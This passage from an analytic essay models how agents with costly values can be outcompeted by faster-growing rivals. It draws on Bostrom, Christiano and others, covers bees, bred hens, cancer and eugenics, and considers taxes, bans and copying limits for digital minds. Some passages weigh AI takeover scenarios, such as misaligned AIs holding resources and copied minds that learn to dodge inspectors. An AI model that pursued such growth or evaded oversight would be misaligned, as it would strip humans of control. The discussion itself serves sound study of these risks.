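| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 200 | 7% |
| 300 | 17% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 600 | 80% |
| 920 | 99% |

For the first two centuries, the change would be easy to miss. Being rare at the start delays the unrestrained only a little, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting ratio. One unrestrained agent among a million restrained ones would need about 1,380 years to equal them in number, only three times as long as if the restrained began with a 99-to-1 majority. The gap in growth rates matters much more. With a gap of a tenth of a percentage point, the 99-to-1 majority would last 4,600 years. Digital minds could go through the process very quickly. If restrained ones doubled every ten days and unrestrained ones every nine, the restrained would lose the same majority in about 600 days.

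In this model, the number of restrained agents never falls, but their share of the population does. By the time the two types are equal in number, the restrained have multiplied about 9,800 times. No real population can grow like that for long. In a full world with a fixed number of places, the same gap would cut the restrained from 99 percent of them to 1 percent in 920 years.

The model assumes that growth rates never change, so neither type benefits from being rare, unlike Millidge's plankton. It also assumes that nobody intervenes, and that all agents keep their type for life and pass it on perfectly. The last assumption matters most, because a modest flow of converts can sustain restraint indefinitely. If 1 percent of unrestrained agents adopt restraint each year, the unrestrained lose their growth advantage. If only 0.4 percent do so, the population settles at 60 percent unrestrained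 and 40 percent restrained. The unrestrained then grow by 2.6 percent a year, and the restrained keep pace because converts make up the difference.

### What inherited fertility shows

Human families are a good test of the argument because demographers have long counted births and people resemble their parents. The statistician R. A. Fisher found in 1930 that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) draws on this and later studies of twins and families. It puts the heritability of fertility, meaning the share of its variation that goes with genetic differences, at 0.2 to 0.4 in countries where families have become small. Before families shrank, it was close to zero. Among Danes born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8 percent with at least four siblings had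 15.1 percent of the cohort's births up to the end of 1994. They were only about 26 by then, so part of the difference may be that people from large families start having children earlier.

The United Nations' forecasts assume that fertility in such countries settles around a long-run average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the standard equation for a trait under selection:

Change in f per generation = h² × (θ − f)

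- f is the average number of children per woman.
- θ is the number of children in the average child's family. It is larger than f, because more children live in large families. If one mother has one child and another has three, f is 2 but θ is 2.5.
- h² is the heritability, which they set at 0.3.

They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent random events. For that distribution, θ is always f + 1. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman in every thirty-year generation, and the equation sets no upper limit. In their projection, world fertility in the last years of this century is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and the population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Europe's fertility reaches 2.46 instead of 1.83.

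This is a useful estimate of how strongly selection might raise fertility, but a poor forecast of fertility itself. Hanson points out in *How Long Will Population Fall?* that the model assumes that, without heritability, fertility would soon stop falling, while according to other papers it may fall far below replacement. Collins and Page acknowledge that cultural change could make fertility rise faster or slower than they project.

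So far, culture has instead lowered birth rates, even in the groups with the most children. The Demographic and Health Surveys cover 48 mainly poorer countries with about 60 percent of the world's births. In all but two of them, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age thirty, on average, than women born in the early 1950s. In India, this average fell in each of sixteen groups that differ in religion, region, schooling and urban or rural residence.

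Children also leave the groups they were born into. The share of Americans who report being religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019, according to the National Survey of Family Growth. On Darwin's argument it should have grown, because religious Americans have more children than other Americans.

Losses of this kind can stop a high-fertility group from growing. If women in such a group have 1.2 daughters each, but only 80 percent of the daughters keep their mothers' ways, each woman leaves 0.96 successors of her own kind, and the group shrinks unless outsiders join. Suppose there is also a low-fertility group whose women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. In the long run, the high-fertility group makes up about three quarters of the population, but the total still shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation.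 Selection has favoured large families without producing growth. The restrained group remains about a quarter of the population because daughters of large families keep joining it.

This shows that the outcome Darwin predicted is not inevitable, though it doesn't refute his prediction about instincts, which concerned thousands of years. A closed sect could still behave as he feared. At nine children per woman, the Hutterites could lose three quarters of their daughters to the outside world and still grow, as long as that birth rate lasted. A digital mind that copied itself exactly would lose nothing in transmission, so the two-type model would fit such minds much better than it fits human families.

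### The same process between societies

A country might stop the unrestrained from taking over at home, for example by limiting everyone to the same number of children, but its neighbours could still outgrow it. If half the world kept its population steady while the other half grew by 1 percent a year, the growing half would contain 73 percent of all people after a century.

Bostrom's argument is about productivity rather than population, since a small rich country can hold off a large poor one. A power that taxes its most efficient workers to support eudaemonic agents produces less than it could, so a rival that puts everything into growth gains on it year after year. Selection for productivity, which the first power has prevented among its own inhabitants, then operates among powers, and the first power ends up marginal, extinct or forced to abandon its policy. It avoids this only if the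 policy happens to maximise output.

Bostrom adds that powers which expect to fall behind may cut back on leisure and art well before any defeat, so that effects of competition that might have taken centuries appear at once. Suppose the restrained agents in the two-type model were a state with 99 percent of the world's wealth. For 200 years it could treat its rival as insignificant, but anyone who calculated the eventual outcome could argue for abandoning restraint while the state was still far ahead. The same foresight would also give the state a reason to propose a treaty early, when its bargaining position was strongest.

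Hanson applies similar reasoning to individuals in *For Long-Term Influence, Pick A Side*. People who want to help everyone equally also belong to families, professions, nations and religions, all of which compete with rivals. When these people spend effort on the whole world instead of their own groups, those groups tend to lose ground, and the wish to help everyone equally becomes rarer as a result. His example is a literary style, which lasts only while families raise people who can enjoy it, firms feed them and nations defend them.

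Hanson concedes that ordinary morality persisted until recently, even though it sometimes required sacrifices for rivals, because people's associates rewarded them for being moral. This weakens the warning considerably, since generosity that attracts allies or imitators can benefit the giver. It is purely a disadvantage only when nobody notices or copies it.

### Growing first and spending later

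These arguments assume that people with good values hold back, but perhaps they don't need to. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants it full of copies of themselves. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that selection among agents who plan ahead favours patience, not selfishness. Suppose two investors both earn 5 percent a year, and one spends 3 percent of the fortune annually while the other spends 1 percent. The patient investor is twice as rich after 35 years and more than seven times as rich after a century, whether the money eventually goes to hospitals or to the investor's own luxuries.

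History has not looked much like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. The first is that animals rarely reason backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives, and the drives that led to more offspring spread. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, while others struggle to grow as a means to something else without compromising their values. The second reason is that values change as they are passed on. Parents cannot choose their children's values, and a foundation gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire. Minds that could plan over long periods and determine their successors' values would avoid both problems.

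A reader objected that such minds might be too inefficient to survive competition with cruder designs. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, but agreed that values could change for the worse during the transition to intelligent machines. He put the chance of avoiding such a change above 50 percent but below 90.

The argument from patience also has a more basic limit, which is that patience helps people with cruel aims as much as people with kind ones. Christiano's optimism therefore also depends on his judgement that people's wishes about the distant future are mostly kind and would become kinder with reflection. Even people who share a kind wish may fail to act on it. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. Each thinks that one contribution makes no difference and spends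 the money on something else, so the eudaemonic agents disappear.

Postponement seems to hold competitors back least in space. In Hanson's race, the colonists who stopped for music at every star fell behind for good, but those who saved all their music for the last star would keep up. Their probes would need one extra instruction telling them to start creating good lives once there was nowhere left to go. A probe that can build factories and find its way between galaxies must already carry a huge amount of information, so one more instruction would add little. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years.

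Even that handicap would eventually be fatal in an endless race, but this race would end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light-years can be reached. Once colonists reached the last of these, anyone who wanted the resources for some other purpose could stop burning them. Until then, the colonists would have to keep the instruction intact through many generations of probes, which error-correcting codes could help them do.

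### Copying a rival's strategy

The strategy-stealing assumption generalises this reply. It holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy, so they have no inherent disadvantage. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagines that AIs with goals unlike ours control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had argued that humans could then divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AIs. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AIs, so humans would keep 99 percent. In the two-type model, the restrained would likewise grow at 3 percent, and the unrestrained would keep a 1 percent share for ever.

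Taylor's argument requires a contest over a fixed total. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the essay, objects that in real contests someone can threaten to destroy things of value. A small group that could wreck the world and wouldn't mind doing so might demand far more than 1 percent, and people who love the world could not convincingly make the same threat. The comment also suggests that influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others. A simple goal is easier for builders of AIs and institutions to check progress towards, and easier for allies to agree on. Profit is much easier to measure than whether people's lives are going well.

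### Races that everyone regrets and rivals who enjoy them

Some contests leave all the competitors worse off than they could have been. Suppose two civilisations can reach 100 galaxies between them, and racing burns 40 percent of the galaxies the racer claims. If both go slowly, each gets 50 galaxies. If both race, each claims 50 and has 30 left. If only one races, it claims 90 and has 54 left, and the other gets 10. The table shows what the first civilisation has left.

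| | Second goes slowly | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First goes slowly | 50 | 10 |
| First races | 54 | 30 |

Each civilisation does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 30 galaxies instead of 50. Arms races have the same structure, because both sides pay for weapons they would rather not need. Coordination can fix this in principle. Both civilisations would gain from a speed limit if each could check that the other was obeying it. They could agree on one even if the first wanted happy people and the second wanted only paperclips, since neither wants to waste galaxies.

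A rival with locust-like values wants to claim galaxies and burn them, and does not care what is left. It gets 50 galaxies whether both sides race or both go slowly, but racing lets it consume them sooner. A truce therefore offers it nothing, and if the other civilisation slowed down to set a good example, the rival would get 90 galaxies instead of 50.

Some bargains might still be possible. The locusts would do better with a guaranteed 55 galaxies than with the 50 they could expect from a race, and the other civilisation would have 45 unburned galaxies instead of 30. Such a treaty would reduce the losses from the contest, but only if the locusts kept their word, and they would still burn every galaxy they received.

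The damage locusts could do depends on how much speed they gain by burning resources. If extra fuel soon stops adding speed, as Sandberg calculates, locusts gain little over patient settlers, who can match their pace and keep most of the resources. If settlers can also defend a galaxy with few resources, the locusts cannot take it later. If attack is easier than defence, the settlers may have to keep arming against neighbours who like having weapons.

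Locusts are an extreme case, chosen because they want what others would agree to stop. A rival with exactly those values may never appear, but competition can push agents part of the way towards them. An organisation that begins to want growth for its own sake can put all its effort into growing, instead of spending some on its original purpose. Christiano's remark about organisations that readily expand suggests that this already happens on a small scale. Rivals that only partly share the locusts' values would create a milder form of the same problem.

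### Scruples that cannot wait

People with good values may also be unable to copy a rival's strategy without violating those values. Someone who refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than someone willing to do either. If the most productive economy depended on misery or tyranny, people who hated such things would have to adopt them or lose to those who did. Liberal societies have competed well for the past century or two, but that is a short time, and they have faced only a few of the possible alternatives.

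Other values take a lot of resources to protect. Anyone who cares about biological humans has to keep them supplied with air, food and somewhere safe to live, and an enemy can attack those supplies. Agents that want their descendants to share their values must spend time and resources checking that they do, which agents that don't care can skip. Stopping to ask whether one is making a terrible mistake also takes time. Some values may also be harder to defend in argument, however good they are, because others are more persuasive.

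Bad agents can have such handicaps too. For example, a conqueror may have taboos or something fragile to protect. Good values are almost certainly at a disadvantage against some possible set of rival values, but they only need to do as well as the rivals that actually appear.

Concern about suffering may be the hardest value to postpone. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on what spacefaring civilisations might value, considers the case for colonising first and pursuing one's real aims afterwards, which it calls the "convergent preemptive colonization argument". The argument works well for settlers who want to create happy minds, since they can do that later, but less well for those who want to prevent misery, because some of it may happen in the meantime.

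Suppose two groups of settlers both value pleasure, but the first hates suffering and the second is indifferent to it. If the fastest way to expand uses worker minds that learn through pain, the first group must use a slower method or accept the pain. It must also prepare for conflicts with strangers before meeting them, since a war could cause enormous suffering. And it has more to fear if its own goals become corrupted, because a civilisation able to create great pleasure could probably create great pain. The second group can ignore all this and leave at once. Members of the first group could join the second group's expedition and argue for caution, but expeditions that listened to them would fall behind those that didn't.

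The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. If caution slowed growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the cautious could keep their majority for thousands of years, and the race for new territory might end before they lost it. Unlike locusts, the indifferent settlers have no reason to refuse a deal. They do not want suffering, so they should be willing to use painless methods in return for a payment that covers the extra cost. But the two groups would have to agree before the probes left, because a probe travelling at close to the speed of light is hard to recall.

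### When coordinated control is needed

Bostrom's case for controlling evolution depends on the assumption that eudaemonic living lowers fitness. If only some people choose it, he writes, then "by assumption" the others prevail. The replies about patience and strategy-stealing are challenges to that assumption, not to the inference he draws from it.

In several situations, what people value can survive without anyone controlling which variants reproduce. Restraint can last if it gains converts at least as fast as it loses ground through births, as the practice of having small families has for two centuries. A valued activity may bring enough competitive benefit to offset its burden, or it may have a niche of its own, as Millidge argues. And people who can put off what they value until a contest is over can compete at full strength in the meantime.

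Avoiding a race that every side would regret does require coordination, but only a little. The two civilisations with 100 galaxies need a speed limit and a way to verify compliance. They don't have to change each other's values or decide which kinds of mind may exist.

Control over reproduction itself becomes necessary when a variant copies itself faithfully, has a lasting growth advantage, will not accept a deal, and threatens something people cannot postpone. The variant must also be able to take what others already hold, or to claim so much new territory that the loss matters. Efficient digital minds without consciousness could meet all these conditions. They could copy themselves exactly and might cost less to run than conscious minds. Consciousness may also be hard to postpone, because a mind that removed its own feelings to compete might not want to restore them afterwards.

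Even an open struggle with such minds might not eliminate eudaemonic agents. Bostrom points out that they could join coalitions with non-eudaemonic agents, and some might make good terms with the side that wins. If minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, those agents would remain safe after the victory. He considers this a wasteful and dangerous way to reach an arrangement that everyone could have made at the beginning. To make it then, however, they would have to decide whether to stop the dangerous variants from arising or to let them arise and keep them from prospering.

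## Two ways to change what spreads: blocking variants and changing payoffs

Bostrom sees only two ways to stop non-eudaemonic agents from taking over. A society can prevent such agents from arising, or it can change conditions so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest in at least one niche. In the Price equation, prevention mainly affects Δz, the changes that occur in copying, while changing conditions affects w, the number of copies each type leaves.

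### Stopping new variants

Copying errors may be the easiest part of the problem. Before running a copy of an upload, an engineer could check several times that it matches the original. Self-replicating machines could carry encrypted instructions, so that a random change would almost certainly wreck the machine instead of producing a new type. Clinics could scan human embryos for mutations, or use cloning to avoid the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction.

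But minds also change after they are made. After some years of work and reading, a perfect copy of a playful, sociable upload could come to care only about output. Someone could connect two harmless modules and create drives that neither had alone. To rule all this out, a society might have to ban enhancement, personal experiments and any change in its own organisation. Bostrom considers such a fossilised world undesirable in itself.

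Some of the variants a society would want to block already exist. Bostrom assumes that at least some people now alive would upload themselves if they could, make many copies, and give up leisure to get ahead. Perfect copying would preserve their ambition just as it would preserve other people's playfulness. To block these variants, such people would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way for that to happen.

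Imperfect screening delays the spread of a faster-growing variant only briefly. In the earlier example of digital minds, unrestrained minds doubled every nine days and restrained ones every ten. If inspectors caught 99 of every 100 unrestrained minds at the start and then stopped looking, they would delay the takeover by only about 600 days. Catching 9,999 of every 10,000 would double the delay. Inspectors would have to keep looking indefinitely, and the minds that multiplied would be those that had learned to avoid them.

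Bostrom therefore treats prevention as a supplement, for cases where the harm is clear and a ban takes few resources and is ethically acceptable. His example is a law against building powerful AIs whose goals are hostile to human values.

### Taxes, subsidies and ownership

Under Bostrom's second option, a society would need to restrain only the non-eudaemonic agents that reduced the total room for eudaemonic life, so it would not have to reshape every niche. Many other non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless, and some would be as useful to eudaemonic agents as other species are to people.

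A ban on outsourcing would be the crudest way to do this. It would also make many jobs less efficient, because Bostrom's scenario assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do them. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it is most valuable. A society could also restrict what non-eudaemonic entities may own and ban the most dangerous types.

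The two-type growth model can be used to estimate roughly how large such a tax would have to be. If the slower type's wealth grows by 2 percent a year and the faster type's by 3 percent, a tax that takes a third of the faster type's return leaves both growing by 2 percent, so neither gains on the other. A lower tax is enough if the government gives the revenue to the slower type, because each payment slows the faster type's growth and speeds up the slower type's. When the two types are equally wealthy, a tax of one sixth of the faster type's return moves half a percentage point of growth from the faster type to the slower, and both grow by 2.5 percent.

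For unequal wealth, let u be the slower type's share of all wealth and τ the fraction of the faster type's return that the government takes. The growth rates, in percent a year, are

faster type: 3 − 3τ

slower type: 2 + 3τ × (1 − u)/u

The factor (1 − u)/u is the faster type's wealth divided by the slower type's, and it determines how much the revenue raises the slower type's growth rate. When τ = u/3, both types grow at the same rate, 3 − u percent.

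| Slower type's share of wealth | Tax that keeps it there | Growth of both types | Time for an untaxed rival growing 3% to double in relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33% | 2.01% | 70 years |
| 50% | 16.7% | 2.5% | 140 years |
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 690 years |
| 1% | 0.33% | 2.99% | 6,900 years |

The more of the wealth eudaemonic agents own, the higher the tax rate needed to maintain their share. A small tax on the other nine tenths comfortably supports them when they own a tenth. When they own nearly everything, the faster type has little wealth to tax, so the government has to take almost the full third.

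A fixed tax rate of one sixth also moves the slower type's share towards half from any starting point. When the slower type is a small minority, it receives a large payment for each unit of wealth it holds, so it grows faster than the majority that pays. If its share rises above half, the payments per unit of wealth become too small to keep it there. The subsidy makes rarity an advantage, which is what protected Millidge's plankton. Starting from 10 percent, the slower type would need about 200 years to reach 40 percent. In principle, a government could start the tax late and still restore the slower type's share, but by then the faster type would own most of the country and could probably block the tax.

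Foreign competition is a separate problem. Suppose a state has 99 percent of the world's wealth and an untaxed rival has the other 1 percent. If the state banned the faster type and grew by 2 percent, the rival would catch up in about 460 years. Catching up would take about 920 years if the state used the tax to hold the two types at equal wealth, and about 4,600 if it reserved only a tenth of its wealth for the slower type. Bostrom does not think any such delay is enough and concludes that only a singleton could sustain the policy indefinitely.

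All these figures assume that both types reinvest everything, that nobody works less or moves abroad to avoid the tax, and that officials can tell the types apart. The last assumption may be the least realistic. Any mind that can pass for conscious could collect a subsidy meant for conscious minds, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. A tax on outsourcing is easier to administer because a purchase leaves a record.

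Limits on ownership would avoid some of this difficulty. If unconscious machines could own nothing, their earnings would go to their owners. But the owners would still compete, and those who put all their income into more machines would get richer faster than those who spent some of it on music. Selection would continue, but among owners instead of machines.

### Why not leave it to those who care?

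Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private spending by people who value eudaemonic life would be enough to support it, even though nobody today thinks it necessary to tax investment so that people will spend more on enjoying themselves.

The first is that property may not be secure. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might seize what others own, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they are less productive, so they would probably lose more than they took. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what somebody already owned, and the faster type would reach unclaimed space first.

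Eudaemonic agents might also lose their tastes, or have successors who never acquire them, faster than converts could make up the loss. Bostrom suggests a partial remedy, which he calls a safety pact. Before altering its own mind, an upload could make a copy and authorise it to reverse the change within a set time if the copy judged the result to be worse.

His third reason is free-riding, as in his example of the million people who each leave others to pay for the survival of eudaemonic agents. The research organisation Forethought has developed this point furthest, in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), which defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such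 as flourishing civilisations. Each person cares a thousand times more about the simulations of themselves.

Suppose a million people each control one galaxy. Each person values any galaxy of flourishing civilisations at 1 and a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000. If everyone acts alone, they all choose simulations and each gets 1,000. If everyone contributes their galaxy to flourishing civilisations, each gets 1,000,000. But a person who keeps their galaxy for simulations while the others contribute gets 999,999 + 1,000, or 1,000,999. Each person therefore does best by letting the others contribute, and if everyone reasons this way, each gets 1,000 again.

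Forethought's researchers initially hoped that a contract could solve this, but they concluded that the best method is still a government that can tax people and spend the money on things they vote for. A contract that takes effect only if all million people sign fails when one of them refuses out of stubbornness or confusion. If 90 percent is enough, anyone who expects the others to reach 90 percent can safely refuse. Minds that could edit their own values, and expected to be offered such a contract, could stop caring about the shared good beforehand so that nobody would ask them to contribute. If everyone did this, nobody would be left who wanted the good.

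The huge gains in the example depend on what people want. Forethought's researchers assume that a second galaxy of simulations is worth as much to its owner as the first, but they are very unsure that people will have such preferences. Many people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money does. Such people would not contribute more just because coordination multiplied the effect of each contribution. Voters could also agree to fund something bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

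### Policing among bees

Some insects have evolved controls on reproduction with measurable effects. A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she has ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Biologists measure relatedness by the share of genes two animals have in common by descent. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a son of the queen. Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. It is 0.375 if the queen mated with one male, but about 0.15 if she mated with ten, as is typical of honeybees. Each worker would therefore gain by laying eggs herself and by stopping other workers from doing so.

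In 1989 the biologists Ratnieks and Visscher tested whether workers stop each other from reproducing. They took queen-laid eggs from normal colonies and worker-laid eggs from colonies without a queen. They used forceps to place both kinds in neighbouring cells of a comb, then put the comb in a third colony. In a later lecture, *Male Production*, Ratnieks shows the comb an hour afterwards, with the queen-laid eggs still there and the worker-laid eggs gone. All 15 colonies tested discriminated against worker-laid eggs. In normal colonies, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

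Peace in a beehive depends on workers constantly removing one another's eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used genetic markers to identify eggs and estimated that workers lay about 7 percent of the male eggs in a colony with a queen. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays any, and the others remove nearly all of these eggs, along with some of the queen's by mistake.

According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, many more workers would lay eggs if nobody interfered. A worker who lays eggs does no other work, so the colony raises fewer young. Her gain also shrinks as more workers lay, because their sons compete for places. In a large colony without policing, the losses and gains balance when the fraction of workers laying is (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the workers' relatedness to each other. For honeybees r is about 0.3, which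 gives 54 percent. When a colony loses its queen, policing stops and about 40 percent of workers lay, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 percent in colonies with a queen.

The queenless colonies are an imperfect comparison, because they are dying and their workers have less to gain from ordinary work. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) provides better evidence by comparing honeybees with nine species of wasp. Fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates killed a larger share of those eggs. Ten species is a small sample, but family ties cannot explain the pattern, since workers in colonies with a queen were more likely to lay in species where they were more closely related. Destroying an egg blocks one copy, but destroying nearly all of them also changes the payoff, because selection then favours workers who don't lay.

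Honeybees block surplus queens at an earlier stage. About half of female larvae would become queens if they could choose, but the adults control their food, and only about one in 10,000 becomes one. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* raise queens and workers in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot ration food. Up to 20 percent of their females become queens, and the workers then kill the ones they don't need. Controlling a resource that every new queen needs wastes far fewer lives than removing queens afterwards.

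Selection also favours ways of escaping control. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers don't destroy, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of two Asian species lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill a queen that destroys their eggs.

Bees have a motive for policing that human enforcers might lack. According to Ratnieks's lecture, workers police each other in all seven of the studied species whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, but in only seven of 34 other species. Bees generally destroy eggs because doing so helps spread their own genes, though relatedness isn't the whole explanation, since some species police without that advantage. An authority that restrained outsourcing would have to pay its inspectors, and the agents being inspected would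 be the inspectors' richest potential employers.

### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders have deliberately changed which hens reproduce. Hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. Breeding from the most productive hens in each cage can make the pecking worse, because some of them do well at the expense of their cagemates.

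In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) selected whole cages instead. He housed the daughters of each father together and kept or rejected the family according to how the group performed. The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, close to the 9.1 percent among unselected hens living alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, and Muir thought that trimming beaks might no longer be necessary.

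The unselected hens lived under different conditions, so they cannot show what ordinary selection would have done in crowded cages. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, describe earlier work that compared the two methods directly, starting from the same stock. In that work, selecting individual hens reduced survival and annual egg production, and the birds pulled out each other's feathers.

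Muir only had to measure the right group and wait for the results. He did not need to know which genes cause pecking or predict which chicks would grow up gentle. This partly answers Huxley's objection that nobody is clever enough to pick good citizens in advance. But Muir owned the birds, could discard whole families, and saw several generations within a few years. A government could copy his measurement by judging companies or towns by the welfare of all their members, but it could not discard those that failed, as Muir did.

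The method also needs groups that differ from one another. In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues selected birds for weight at 43 days, counting dead birds as weighing nothing. They kept some in cages of half-siblings and others in cages of unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection among the relatives and by 0.13 grams among the others, and deaths were 6.6 percent and 8.5 percent respectively. An aggressive bird caged with its relatives suffers because they tend to be aggressive too, but in a mixed cage it can benefit from gentle neighbours. This is the effect of r in Frank's model. Comparing companies would similarly achieve little if every company had the same mix of ruthless and generous people. Rejecting whole families also leaves fewer families to breed from, and the resulting inbreeding limits future improvement.

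### How control fails in cancer

An animal's body depends on strict limits on how its cells reproduce. A mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants, even if those descendants eventually kill the animal. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, describe this as selection at two levels. Selection among cells favours faster multiplication, while selection among animals favours defences that hold cancer off long enough for the animal to reproduce.

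These defences include both of Bostrom's methods. *Cancer, collapse, and the politics of somatic evolution* (Salzet, 2026) groups them into three layers. Genes inside each cell can stop it dividing or make it die when its DNA is damaged. Immune cells attack abnormal cells from outside. Tissue structure confines long-lived dividing cells to small protected places, while limits on space and resources reduce what a cheating cell could gain.

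Cancer usually develops as these layers weaken one after another. TP53 is one of the most important genes in the first layer. While it works, many harmful mutations cause the cell to kill itself. Once a mutation disables TP53, the cell can survive further damage and accumulate mutations much faster. Ageing and chronic inflammation can disrupt the tissue structure, and some tumour cells lose the surface markers that immune cells use to recognise them. The same could happen in a society if the first variant to escape its rules also weakened enforcement against others.

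A body can't block every new variant, because any system that copies itself sometimes makes mistakes. Laplane and colleagues report that ultraviolet light accounts for more than 80 percent of what drives melanomas, and people can avoid much of that exposure. But internal processes account for more than 95 percent of what drives gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Complex bodies have evolved independently at least ten times, among animals, plants, algae and fungi, and *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* finds cancer or something like it in every such lineage.

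Even so, bodies can control their cells very well. A whale has far more cells than a mouse and lives much longer, so it should be more likely to develop cancer. *Shrinking to bird size with dinosaur-level cancer defences* notes that larger and longer-lived species do not clearly get more cancer, though some studies disagree. The likely reason is that selection strengthened their defences as they evolved larger bodies. This required a great many animals, most of whose weaker defences died with them. A single world authority would have no rivals, so selection among authorities could not improve its defences in this way.

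Cancer treatment also gives a reason to be careful with total bans. Doctors often give the highest dose a patient can tolerate, hoping to kill every tumour cell. If a few resistant cells survive, they can spread quickly into the space the others have left. An alternative called adaptive therapy reduces the dose when the tumour shrinks, so that cells sensitive to the drug survive and compete with the resistant ones. Banning every efficient but unconscious mind might likewise leave whoever could evade the ban without competitors, whereas a tax would leave law-abiding competitors in place. Salzet warns that cells have no intentions and that the political comparison is only a way of organising ideas. The comparison identifies a way in which a ban could fail, but it does not show that a tax would work.

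### Rules for minds that can be copied

Human societies can give every newborn a future vote and a claim to support because people, unlike digital minds, reproduce slowly. If a party had 1 percent of the voters and its supporters could copy themselves, seven doublings would give it a majority.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that human norms cannot always be applied unchanged to digital minds. They conclude that once someone can mass-produce voters who will reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate the creation of those voters or give up one person, one vote in its present form. Bostrom also warns that guaranteed incomes would bankrupt a state that allowed unlimited copying, so welfare presents a similar choice.

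Either of Bostrom's methods could apply here. Requiring a licence for each copy would block unwanted reproduction. Dividing the original's vote among its copies would remove the political reward for copying. A state could also require anyone who makes a mind to provide for it. If running a mind costs 3 units a year and capital earns 3 percent, the maker would have to set aside 100 units for each copy. The number of minds could then grow no faster than the wealth available to support them.

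Such limits would protect humans from being outnumbered, but they also matter because digital minds might have strong moral claims. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds whose claims to resources could be stronger than any human's, for instance because they get far more well-being from the same resources. Equal treatment could then harm humans unintentionally. As *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains, an equal income for everyone could fall below what a human needs to survive, because digital minds might be very numerous and cheap to run. One possible compromise gives digital minds 99.99 percent of all resources and humans 0.01 percent, which could still make every human wealthy in a sufficiently rich civilisation.

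*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the argument conflates the claim that one digital mind might benefit more from a resource than one human would with the claim that a huge number of digital minds might outweigh humans simply by being numerous. The difference matters for rules on copying, because a society can decide how many minds to create before any of them exists and has a claim to resources. Once they exist, restricting their share could be a serious injustice.

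None of these rules would end selection among digital minds. If makers had to pay for their copies, those who most wanted copies would save for them, and their kind would gradually become more common. A strict licence could prevent this, but somebody would have to decide who could reproduce and how often, a power that governments have already claimed over human beings.

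## Attempts to control human reproduction

Governments first claimed that power on a large scale in the name of eugenics. Francis Galton, an English scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word in 1883 for the science of improving the human stock. He mainly wanted talented people to marry each other and have more children, but many later eugenicists wanted to stop people they considered "unfit" from having any. They warned that the "unfit" were outbreeding the "fit", and they persuaded legislatures that the remedy was surgical sterilization.

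### Sterilisation by law

Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* reports that by 1940 American doctors had sterilised 18,552 people classed as insane, half of them in California. Many other victims were labelled "feebleminded". According to *Racialization and Reproduction*, doctors usually based this label on a mental test and applied it to people who seemed unable to work productively or behave normally. The laws named heredity as the criterion, but poverty or sex outside marriage could be enough to get someone sterilised.

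Virginia chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, to test its 1924 sterilisation law. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. The state argued that Buck, her mother and her baby were all feebleminded. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The institution then sterilised Buck. Her daughter, whom the state had called feebleminded as a baby, made the school honour roll before she died at eight.

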